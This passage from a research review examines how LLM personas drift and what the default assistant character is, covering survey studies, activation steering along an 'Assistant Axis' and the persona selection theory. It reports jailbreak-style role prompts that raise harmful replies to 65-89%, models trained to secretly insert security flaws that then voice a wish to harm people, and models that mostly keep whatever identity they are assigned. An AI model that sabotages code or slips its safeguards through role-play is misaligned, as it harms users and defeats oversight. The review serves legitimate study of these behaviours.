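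This is fairly good evidence of a steady default, because the models returned to it while they were still instructed to keep the persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the persona prompt becomes diluted as the conversation grows. The requests themselves could also be responsible. People normally send recipe requests to an assistant, so each one may make an assistant's reply more likely, as Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account would predict. Personas faded faster under ordinary requests even after the researchers allowed for differences in length, which supports this second explanation.

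A persona's opinions may fade at a different rate from its way of speaking. A vampire's distinctive speech can show in any reply, but a retired farmer's view of the death penalty appears only when someone asks about it. A researcher could ask a conservative persona the same opinion question after 0, 50 and 100 ordinary requests. Without such a check, giving a persona a long questionnaire in one conversation is risky, because the persona's effect on the answers might shrink between the first question and the last.

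A persona should also hold across different tasks. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics. The models filled in surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered questions in chat. GPT-4o judged which traits each piece of writing showed, and the researchers measured consistency with normalized entropy:

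H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of replies that show trait i, and n is the number of possible traits. H is 0 if every reply shows the same trait and 1 if the replies are evenly split. A reply that showed no clear trait counted as evenly split.

Happy and sad personas were very consistent, with average scores of 0.00–0.26 depending on the model (lower is more consistent). Political personas were less consistent, at 0.36–0.70, partly because answers about music or family rarely mention politics, and leaving it out counted as inconsistency. In chat, models expressed the traits in their persona no more consistently than traits the persona didn't mention.

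Unless a stereotype affected those other traits, the models wrote as happy, agreeable, conscientious and open people, and most leaned slightly left and libertarian. Reusens and colleagues call this the default persona. This pattern suggests that a persona prompt replaces only part of the default, along with whatever the model associates with that part. A sad persona, for example, also came across as more introverted and less conscientious than a happy one.

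The political side of this default was weak, however. When the persona was unrelated to politics, the scores for political consistency were 0.71–0.92, not far from an even split. A model can therefore lean left on a survey but show almost no political leaning in an essay or a chat about its day. Describing the survey answers as the model's worldview would overstate how much they shape its other writing.

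Adding context can make a model more or less consistent. Reusens and colleagues found that a follow-up exchange improved consistency slightly, but Tosato and colleagues found that keeping earlier questions and answers in the prompt could greatly increase variation in small models. Step-by-step reasoning also generally increased variation. Some personas, such as a Buddhist monk, varied less from one run to the next than the ordinary assistant, while others, such as a persona with schizophrenia, varied more.

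### What a model states and what it answers

A model may have better information about a group than its answers in persona suggest. To test this, a researcher can ask it what percentage of the group would choose each option, then compare those figures with the answers it gives when playing a member of the group. If the two match, any mistakes in the persona probably come from wrong information about the group. If they don't, answering in character is changing the result.

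In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared models' stated and produced distributions on questions from the World Values Survey. The stated distribution was the percentages a model wrote out for the options, and the produced distribution was the probabilities it gave to them when answering as a typical respondent. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of questions, averaged over three open models.

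| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Stated | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the real distribution | 0.84–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Closeness of the top answer to the real one | 0.77–0.81 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Spread of answers (real people: 0.77) | 0.83–0.87 | 0.17–0.51 |

The stated percentages matched real people's answers better mainly because they were spread out, as people's answers are. They did not indicate the most common answer more accurately. When the models answered in character, they put most of the probability on one or two options. Earlier studies found the same lack of variety in simulated survey respondents.

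*Speak vs. Know* treats the stated percentages as the model's knowledge, but they may overstate what the model knows. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the percentages OLMo-3.1 32B stated when the prompt named no country, although the model's training text contained almost no Mongolian. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so a model that knew nothing about them would score well by giving every option a similar percentage. Flat percentages also make the 37% harder to interpret. If a model states 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, its top answer barely leads the others, so it means very little if the model produces a different answer.

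To fix this, Liu, Kaneko and Chu mix the two distributions. Across six models and three other sets of survey data, the mixture matched the model's top answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages alone, but its average distance from the human answers rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. Mixing improves the simulation, but researchers studying a model's assumptions should keep the two distributions separate, because the difference between them is part of what they need to explain.

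*Bias Runs Deep* provides a clearer example of the same split. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 rejected the idea that disability affects mathematical ability, yet it refused to do maths when assigned the persona of a disabled person. Giving a model a task that its assumptions about a group could affect is therefore a better test of those assumptions than asking about them.

The comparison is also useful without a persona. The researcher asks the model to estimate how people in general would respond, then compares the estimate with the model's own answer. This tests whether the default is simply the answer the model expects most people to give. For the three models, the two top answers differed on 32–44% of the questions. If a model estimates that a clear majority supports the death penalty but answers "disagree" itself, its default can't be an estimate of majority opinion and must come from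 a narrower standpoint or from something that assistant training added.

### Whether constancy is a better sign than movement

If a model gives the same answer even when its persona calls for a different one, compliance with the persona prompt can't explain that answer. Unchanged answers therefore seem to be better evidence of a disposition than changed ones.

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200 random personas each to see how constant their ratings stayed. Each persona combined traits such as age, religion, occupation and country, and the models rated statements about moral values on a six-point scale. Lee and colleagues calculated an inertia score for each value, which is 1 if every persona gives the same rating and 0 if the ratings are evenly spread across the scale. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence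 between the ratings with and without personas, which is 0 if personas don't change the distribution of ratings.

| Moral value | Inertia | Divergence from the default | Ratings on the two most common options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Avoiding harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Group loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

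Ratings for fairness and harm stayed much the same across personas, while the other three ratings changed more. In a related questionnaire, the average rating for tradition was 2.48 for non-religious personas and 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. The persona's sex made almost no difference to any value.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models have built-in value preferences, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They drew three sets of 200 personas and found that the models' average answers correlated at about 0.99 between sets. The averages would match that closely even if every persona had a large effect, just as two random samples of the public give similar averages although the people in them disagree.

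Agreement among real people could also explain the pattern. One statement is that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Most people of any age, religion or income would probably agree, so a model that played all of them accurately would give nearly constant answers. Most of the random traits also have no bearing on cruelty to animals, so they give the model little reason to express a different view. A stronger test would use a persona who doesn't care about animals.

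Safety training is another possible cause, which Lee and colleagues suggest along with the moral views common in the training text. A model might avoid endorsing harm under any persona because developers trained it not to produce such answers. That would still be a lasting tendency, but it might only limit what the model writes, without affecting how it judges other people's actions or gives advice. Tasks that don't require the model to endorse anything should show whether the tendency has these wider effects.

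The questionnaire itself can also produce constant answers. A model that tends to agree with every statement will seem to have firm values. Researchers usually correct for this by measuring each value against the model's average rating, so a positive score means the model rates that value above average. When Lee and colleagues randomised the order of the items, the corrected score for avoiding harm fell from +0.60 to +0.14, while authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08 and fairness from −0.29 to +0.04. They report a correlation of 0.77 between the two orders, but the five average scores correlate at only about 0.49. The order of the items therefore explains much of the apparent strength of these preferences, although harm stayed above average and authority below.

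Answers that stay the same across personas are most informative on questions where real groups disagree. Suppose 30% of one group and 80% of another support a statement about obeying authority, and a model gives 55% support when playing either. Accurate role-play can't produce that result. If 55% is also the model's default, and the figure holds under new wordings, in essays and late in a conversation, a disposition becomes a reasonable explanation. But a model that can't distinguish the two groups would give the same answers, so it would help to ask for each group's views as well. If the model correctly gives 30% and 80% but still answers 55% as both, that inability isn't the cause, and the researcher can look for the cause in the model's training or its internal activity.

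## Looking for the default character inside the model

Prompt comparisons use only the text a model produces. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), researchers can also record the activity inside the network as it generates text, and alter that activity to see what changes. This lets them check whether the assistant character has a recognisable internal state, and whether that state existed before assistant training.

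### How a direction can stand for a trait

A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and the final version determines the probabilities for the next token (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations for each token at each layer, so each list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

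Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. To find the direction for a trait, researchers can average the activations from replies that show it, then subtract the average from replies that don't. If v is the resulting direction and h is the activations for a new reply, then

s = (h · v) / |v|

gives the reply's position along v. Suppose a model had only two activations. Its default replies average (3, 1) and its replies in other roles average (1, 2), so v is (2, −1). The default average scores 2.24 and the role average scores 0. A new reply at (2, 2) scores 0.89, which puts it 40% of the way from the role average to the default.

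A high score could still come from something else, such as the subject of the reply. Researchers test for this by steering, or adding a multiple of the direction v to the model's activations while it writes. If the trait then becomes stronger, the direction influences behaviour.

### Mapping hundreds of roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues used this method to find where the assistant sits among other characters. Claude Sonnet 4 helped them write 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and five system prompts for each. With each prompt, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", for a total of 1,200 replies per role from each model. The researchers also collected 1,200 default replies, with either no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself".

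Another model graded the replies, and the researchers dropped those that didn't take on the role. For each role, they averaged the remaining replies' activations at a middle layer of the network to get a vector. They computed a separate vector for replies in which the model played the role but still called itself an AI. The result was 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model.

Principal component analysis then found the direction along which these vectors differ most, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions covered 70% of the variation. The first direction was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It ran from bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

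The default replies were not used to find this direction, yet they landed within 3% of the consultant end of the range. On the next nine directions, they were 27–50% of the range from the nearer edge. The assistant is therefore an extreme character in one respect and fairly ordinary in the others. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default average minus the average of the fully played roles. This axis points in much the same direction as the leading component.

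| Model | Roles closest to the default | Traits closest to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious |
| Qwen 3 32B | Interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive |

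Fools, zealots and narcissists were among the furthest roles from the default in Gemma and Llama, while poets, pirates and leviathans were among the furthest in Qwen.

This is an internal version of the least-change search and has the same weakness, because a label like "generalist" gives the model almost nothing to change. None of the roles in the table specifies a race, religion or party, so they describe a way of working more than a social identity.

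### Moving a model along the axis

To test the axis, the researchers chose 50 roles that models usually play while still calling themselves an AI, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Steering slightly away from the assistant made the models more likely to fully take on the role. In the role of an economist, Qwen normally replied that a lab at Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama's new identities were human about half the time, while Gemma's were mostly nonhuman. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

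Prompts that told a model to play a character willing to do harm produced harmful replies 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the harmful question alone. Steering the model towards the assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful replies to these prompts, so the axis affects how the model behaves as well as what it calls itself.

Models also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, requests for help with code or writing kept all three models near the default, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply well (R² of 0.53–0.77), which fits the earlier finding that assigned characters fade faster under ordinary requests. The default that worldview studies try to measure may therefore not be a single state. Even with no assigned identity, a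 model may be further from its usual character when it answers a question about grief than when it answers one about tax.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether assistant training creates the axis. They took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models, which completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times for each opening and steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions describing therapists and consultants, and more traits such as "friendly" and "helpful". The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from the original training text, with the idea of being an AI added later.

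The same steering produced fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose, which is the closest this experiment comes to a finding about worldview. This is consistent with Tan and Lee's result that atheist labels changed a model's dialogue less than religious ones. But speakers usually describe only one job, so a rise in therapists would reduce the share of preachers even if the axis had nothing to do with religion.

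### Why a position among roles is not a set of opinions

Measuring activations can show whether a persona has replaced the assistant or only changed its answers, which comparing prompts can't do. If a simulated conservative stays near the default on the axis, much of the assistant is still there, and its opinions may be affecting the persona's. A researcher can check this without relying on multiple-choice questions.

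The axis cannot show what those opinions are. A conservative consultant and a progressive one would both be close to the assistant end if they spoke in the same professional manner. In *The Assistant Axis*, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives more harmful replies. Across all roles, a model's position on the axis explained about 15–27% of the variation in how often it answered a harmful question.

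Together, the role directions explained only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the reply, but it could also include opinions.

A researcher could study opinions this way by subtracting the model's average activations as a progressive persona from its average activations as a conservative one. This would give a political axis, and the default replies would have a position on it. However, any mistakes in the two impersonations would affect the axis, as they affect comparisons of the personas' answers.

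### Where values appear in the layers

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for values using statements instead of role-play. They gave three small models sentences that fit or didn't fit 14 personas, including conservatives, liberals, utilitarians and moral nihilists. At each of the models' 32 layers, they measured how well the activations separated the two kinds of sentence.

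The groups were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the distance between their centres grew from 0.4 in an early layer to 27.6 in the last. But activations usually get larger from layer to layer, which increases every distance. The silhouette score, which doesn't depend on scale and can be at most 1, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. The early layer already separated the sentences fairly well, so judging by distance alone may exaggerate how concentrated values are at the end of the network.

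Cintas and colleagues then searched the last layer of Llama 3 8B for the activations that best identified each persona. The five ethical personas shared 17.6% of the 4,096 activations, while the four political ones shared 9.4%. Between 2.1% and 5.5% of the activations were unique to each political persona, compared with 0.4–1.4% for each ethical one. The researchers conclude that the model encodes political views more distinctly than ethical ones.

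The choice of statements could explain some of this. Two of the political personas, an opponent of immigration and an opponent of LGBTQ rights, each have a distinct vocabulary, while utilitarians and their critics use many of the same words. The models also only read the statements, and a model has to recognise a conservative statement whether it is playing a conservative or a progressive who rejects it. Recognising the statement therefore doesn't reveal the model's default opinion.

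Choices are better evidence. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered models pairs of tasks, recorded which one they chose, and scored each task from those choices. They then looked for a direction in the activations that predicted the scores. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. In Gemma, adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other could change the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%.

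In Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, while predictions carried over best to other tests at layer 32. So the layer where a preference is easiest to read may not be the layer where it most influences the choice. This is another reason not to assume that values take effect in the last third of the layers.

### What a persona keeps from the assistant

Gilg and colleagues found the preference direction using the default assistant, then tested it on other personas. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. If the direction encoded only the assistant's preferences, its predictions should have correlated with the evil persona's preferences at about the same level. They actually correlated at +0.24. This is weak, but steering along the direction also changed the choices of every persona tested. The model seems to reuse part of an internal scale from worse to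 better, while the persona changes which tasks score highly. A researcher who finds such a scale needs to know which persona was active before interpreting it as anyone's values.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines more specific parts of the assistant character. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Gemma 3 4B replied to emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In a separate condition, it wrote stories about characters expressing emotions. The researchers steered each promising feature up and down to see what it did.

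A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every role-play character. Another feature, linked to being a language model made by Google, was active in 11–68% of samples, depending on the character. In stories, almost all the features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a core of the assistant remains in role-play characters but not in story characters.

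If opinions behave like these traits, asking for a story in which a farmer gives his view of a carbon tax might produce a cleaner contrast with the default than telling the model to be a farmer. But the study didn't test opinions, and an emotional user talked to the character in the role-play but not in the stories. This difference matters because nearly any kindhearted character would respond to the user's feelings.

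### Taking the assistant identity away

In May 2026, a researcher tried the reverse of assigning a persona. Using reinforcement learning, the researcher trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to stop identifying as AI without telling them what to be instead. The training used about 200 prompts about identity. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on three qualities, and the reward combined the scores:

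reward = 0.60 × avoiding references to being an AI + 0.20 × engagement + 0.20 × coherent identity

Mistral's persona was a Catholic American woman, usually an immigrant or the child of immigrants. Her name sometimes changed, but the rest of her biography stayed much the same. Llama's persona was different each time, usually a rural working-class American, although its answers about an ordinary day were consistently in the voice of a park ranger named Emily. When the prompt asked what they were if they weren't human, Mistral answered as a house cat and Llama as various wild animals.

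The researcher also asked the models 35 political and social questions before and after this training, along with five factual questions as a control. A judge scored the answers from 1 (conservative) to 5 (progressive) and separately rated how direct they were. Both models became more direct in every category and more progressive on most topics.

The experiment can't show that these characters were in the model all along, underneath the assistant, because each model had only one training run. Sampling many replies from that run shows that the trained model is consistent, but a second run might have produced a different character.

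The reward also favoured detailed life stories over flat denials of being an AI. For example, a flat denial might score 100 for avoiding AI references, 10 for engagement and 50 for coherence, for a total of 72. A detailed life story might score 100, 90 and 90, for a total of 96, winning only because it is more engaging and coherent. The researcher had added the engagement score because earlier versions produced little except denials and evasions. The training therefore selected for vivid biographies, and the judge's preferences may have influenced which ones.

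The political shift could come from the models hedging less. Suppose a model gives a neutral answer, scored 3, to eight of ten questions and a mildly progressive answer, scored 4, to the other two. Its average is 3.2. If it later gives the neutral answer to only two questions and the mildly progressive answer to the other eight, its average rises to 3.8 without any change in its leanings. The biographies are a less likely cause, at least for Llama, since biographies of rural working-class Americans would more plausibly move the answers to the right.

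The different results from steering are further evidence against a single hidden person. Steering Llama 3.3 70B away from the assistant produced a mixture of human and nonhuman identities, then mystical prose, while training Llama 3.1 8B in this experiment produced park rangers. The experiments used different models, but the character that appears probably depends on how researchers remove the assistant.

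### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the role-play account into a theory of what assistant training does. It argues that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a chatbot's behaviour follows largely from that character's traits.

The theory's best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code that users had asked for, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people. According to the theory, the models had learned to act like the sort of person who would sabotage code without being asked, and a malicious person would also say malicious things. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code.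 The code was essentially the same, but writing it on request no longer suggested malice.

The theory also explains some odd behaviour that developers had no reason to reward. In an answer about sugar cravings, Claude referred to "our ancestors", and while running a vending machine business it told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer. There is also evidence from inside the models. A feature that was more active in versions of GPT-4o with this kind of broad misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotions as detectably as the assistants built from them. That finding fits the theory, but any account in which training reuses what the base model learned would also predict it.

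If the theory is right, part of a default worldview could be a by-product of selecting a character, as Guive suggested for the personal details that Claude invents. A good test would be to train a base model only on polite, nonpolitical conversations and see whether its political answers change. If they moved left, selecting the character would have produced the lean without any trainer rewarding it.

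### What might lie behind the characters

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant character fully explains a chatbot's behavior. They describe several views of what else might have goals or dispositions, including one named after the shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. Each view leads to a different interpretation of a persona shift.

| View | What has goals or dispositions | What a persona shift measures |
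|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | The difference between two characters |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Possibly a switch to another character, triggered by a cue in the prompt |
| Actor | Another human-like character, which plays the assistant | The difference between two performances that may share the actor's bias |
| Author | The implied writer, or the story itself | One scene, which may not predict how the story continues |
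| Shoggoth | The network, whose goals may not be human-like | The difference between two masks, which may not reveal those goals |

The router view offers another explanation for the large effect of a conservative asker in Törnberg and Schimmel's study. The prompt might select a different character who sincerely holds conservative views, rather than causing one character to adapt to its audience. Surveys alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but the model's activations might, because a switch of character should change many traits at once, while accommodation might change only the opinions.

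Marks and colleagues report a test in which the model continues a user's message instead of answering as the assistant. The message announced a coin flip that would decide between a harmless task about dice (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). It stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the harmless task appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin stood for which task. The base model typically gave each side about an even chance.

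This is good evidence that assistant training changes more than how one character behaves, but it doesn't settle who has the preference. The shoggoth view is that the network itself has acquired it, while the operating system view is that the assistant's traits have leaked into text that other characters write. Similar leakage could explain why some answers stay the same under every persona, so constant answers wouldn't prove that there is anything behind the characters.

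Other evidence weighs against a network with strong goals of its own. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with file metadata, much as a base model might. Gilg and colleagues also trained probes on several personas together and found no clear set of preferences separate from those of the personas. That makes a single agent behind all the personas less likely in the models they tested, though a linear probe could miss one. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more sceptical of the whole approach and calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour.

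Philosophers disagree about a related question, which is what entity has the opinions. In the abstract for Lehigh University's Selfridge Lecture, David Chalmers argues that users talk to something tied to a single conversation's thread of memory, not to the abstract model. Beckmann and Butlin favour three candidates: the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all of the model's conversations.

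The interpretation of repeated sampling depends on whether one persona spans all conversations or each conversation has its own speaker. Suppose a model answers a question in 100 separate conversations and agrees 60 times. If there is one persona, it is undecided, with a slight lean towards agreement. If there are separate speakers, 60 of the 100 agree. The persona shift is the same number either way, but it measures a change in one character's tendency in the first case and a difference between two populations in the second.

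### Which identities models prefer

Offering a model different descriptions of itself is another way to look for dispositions. For *The Artificial Self*, researchers gave 15 models one of seven identities in the system prompt, then had them rate a switch to each of the others from −2 to +2. The average rating was +0.59 for an identity based on the model's weights and +0.58 for one based on its character. A purely professional role scored −0.02, and a description that contradicted itself scored −1.72. A complete rewording of the weights identity scored +0.58, so the ratings depended on the description's meaning, not its exact wording.

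A second experiment separated the effect of the identity on offer from the effect of the one the model already had. When the prompt said only that they were an AI assistant, 11 of 13 models rated the character-based identity highest. But when researchers assigned any of six fuller identities, the models chose to keep it 75–96% of the time. Depending on the model, the appeal of the identity on offer explained 22–55% of the variation in ratings, and the assigned identity explained 15–55%.

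The follow-up *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* tested how much a model's preference for keeping its assigned identity depends on that identity's content, by giving five models contradictory versions of all six identities. Averaged across the models, the assigned contradictory identity received the highest rating in 36 of 48 setups. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this, since they preferred their assigned identity every time. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes defended them, in one case as a sign of "genuine uncertainties".

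A model's approval of its current identity is therefore poor evidence of a disposition, even when that identity is a helpful assistant. Preferences that persist across identities are more informative. In the follow-up, every coherent identity scored higher on average than its contradictory version, even though models never saw the two side by side. Such preferences can still come from developers' instructions, since companies train their models how to describe themselves.

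The same design could test political dispositions. A researcher could assign a model a conservative, centrist or progressive identity and have it rate keeping that identity and switching to each of the others. If every identity rated itself highest, the ratings would mainly reflect the assigned persona. If the conservative and the centrist both rated a switch to the progressive identity above a switch to each other, that preference would be harder to attribute to the assigned persona.
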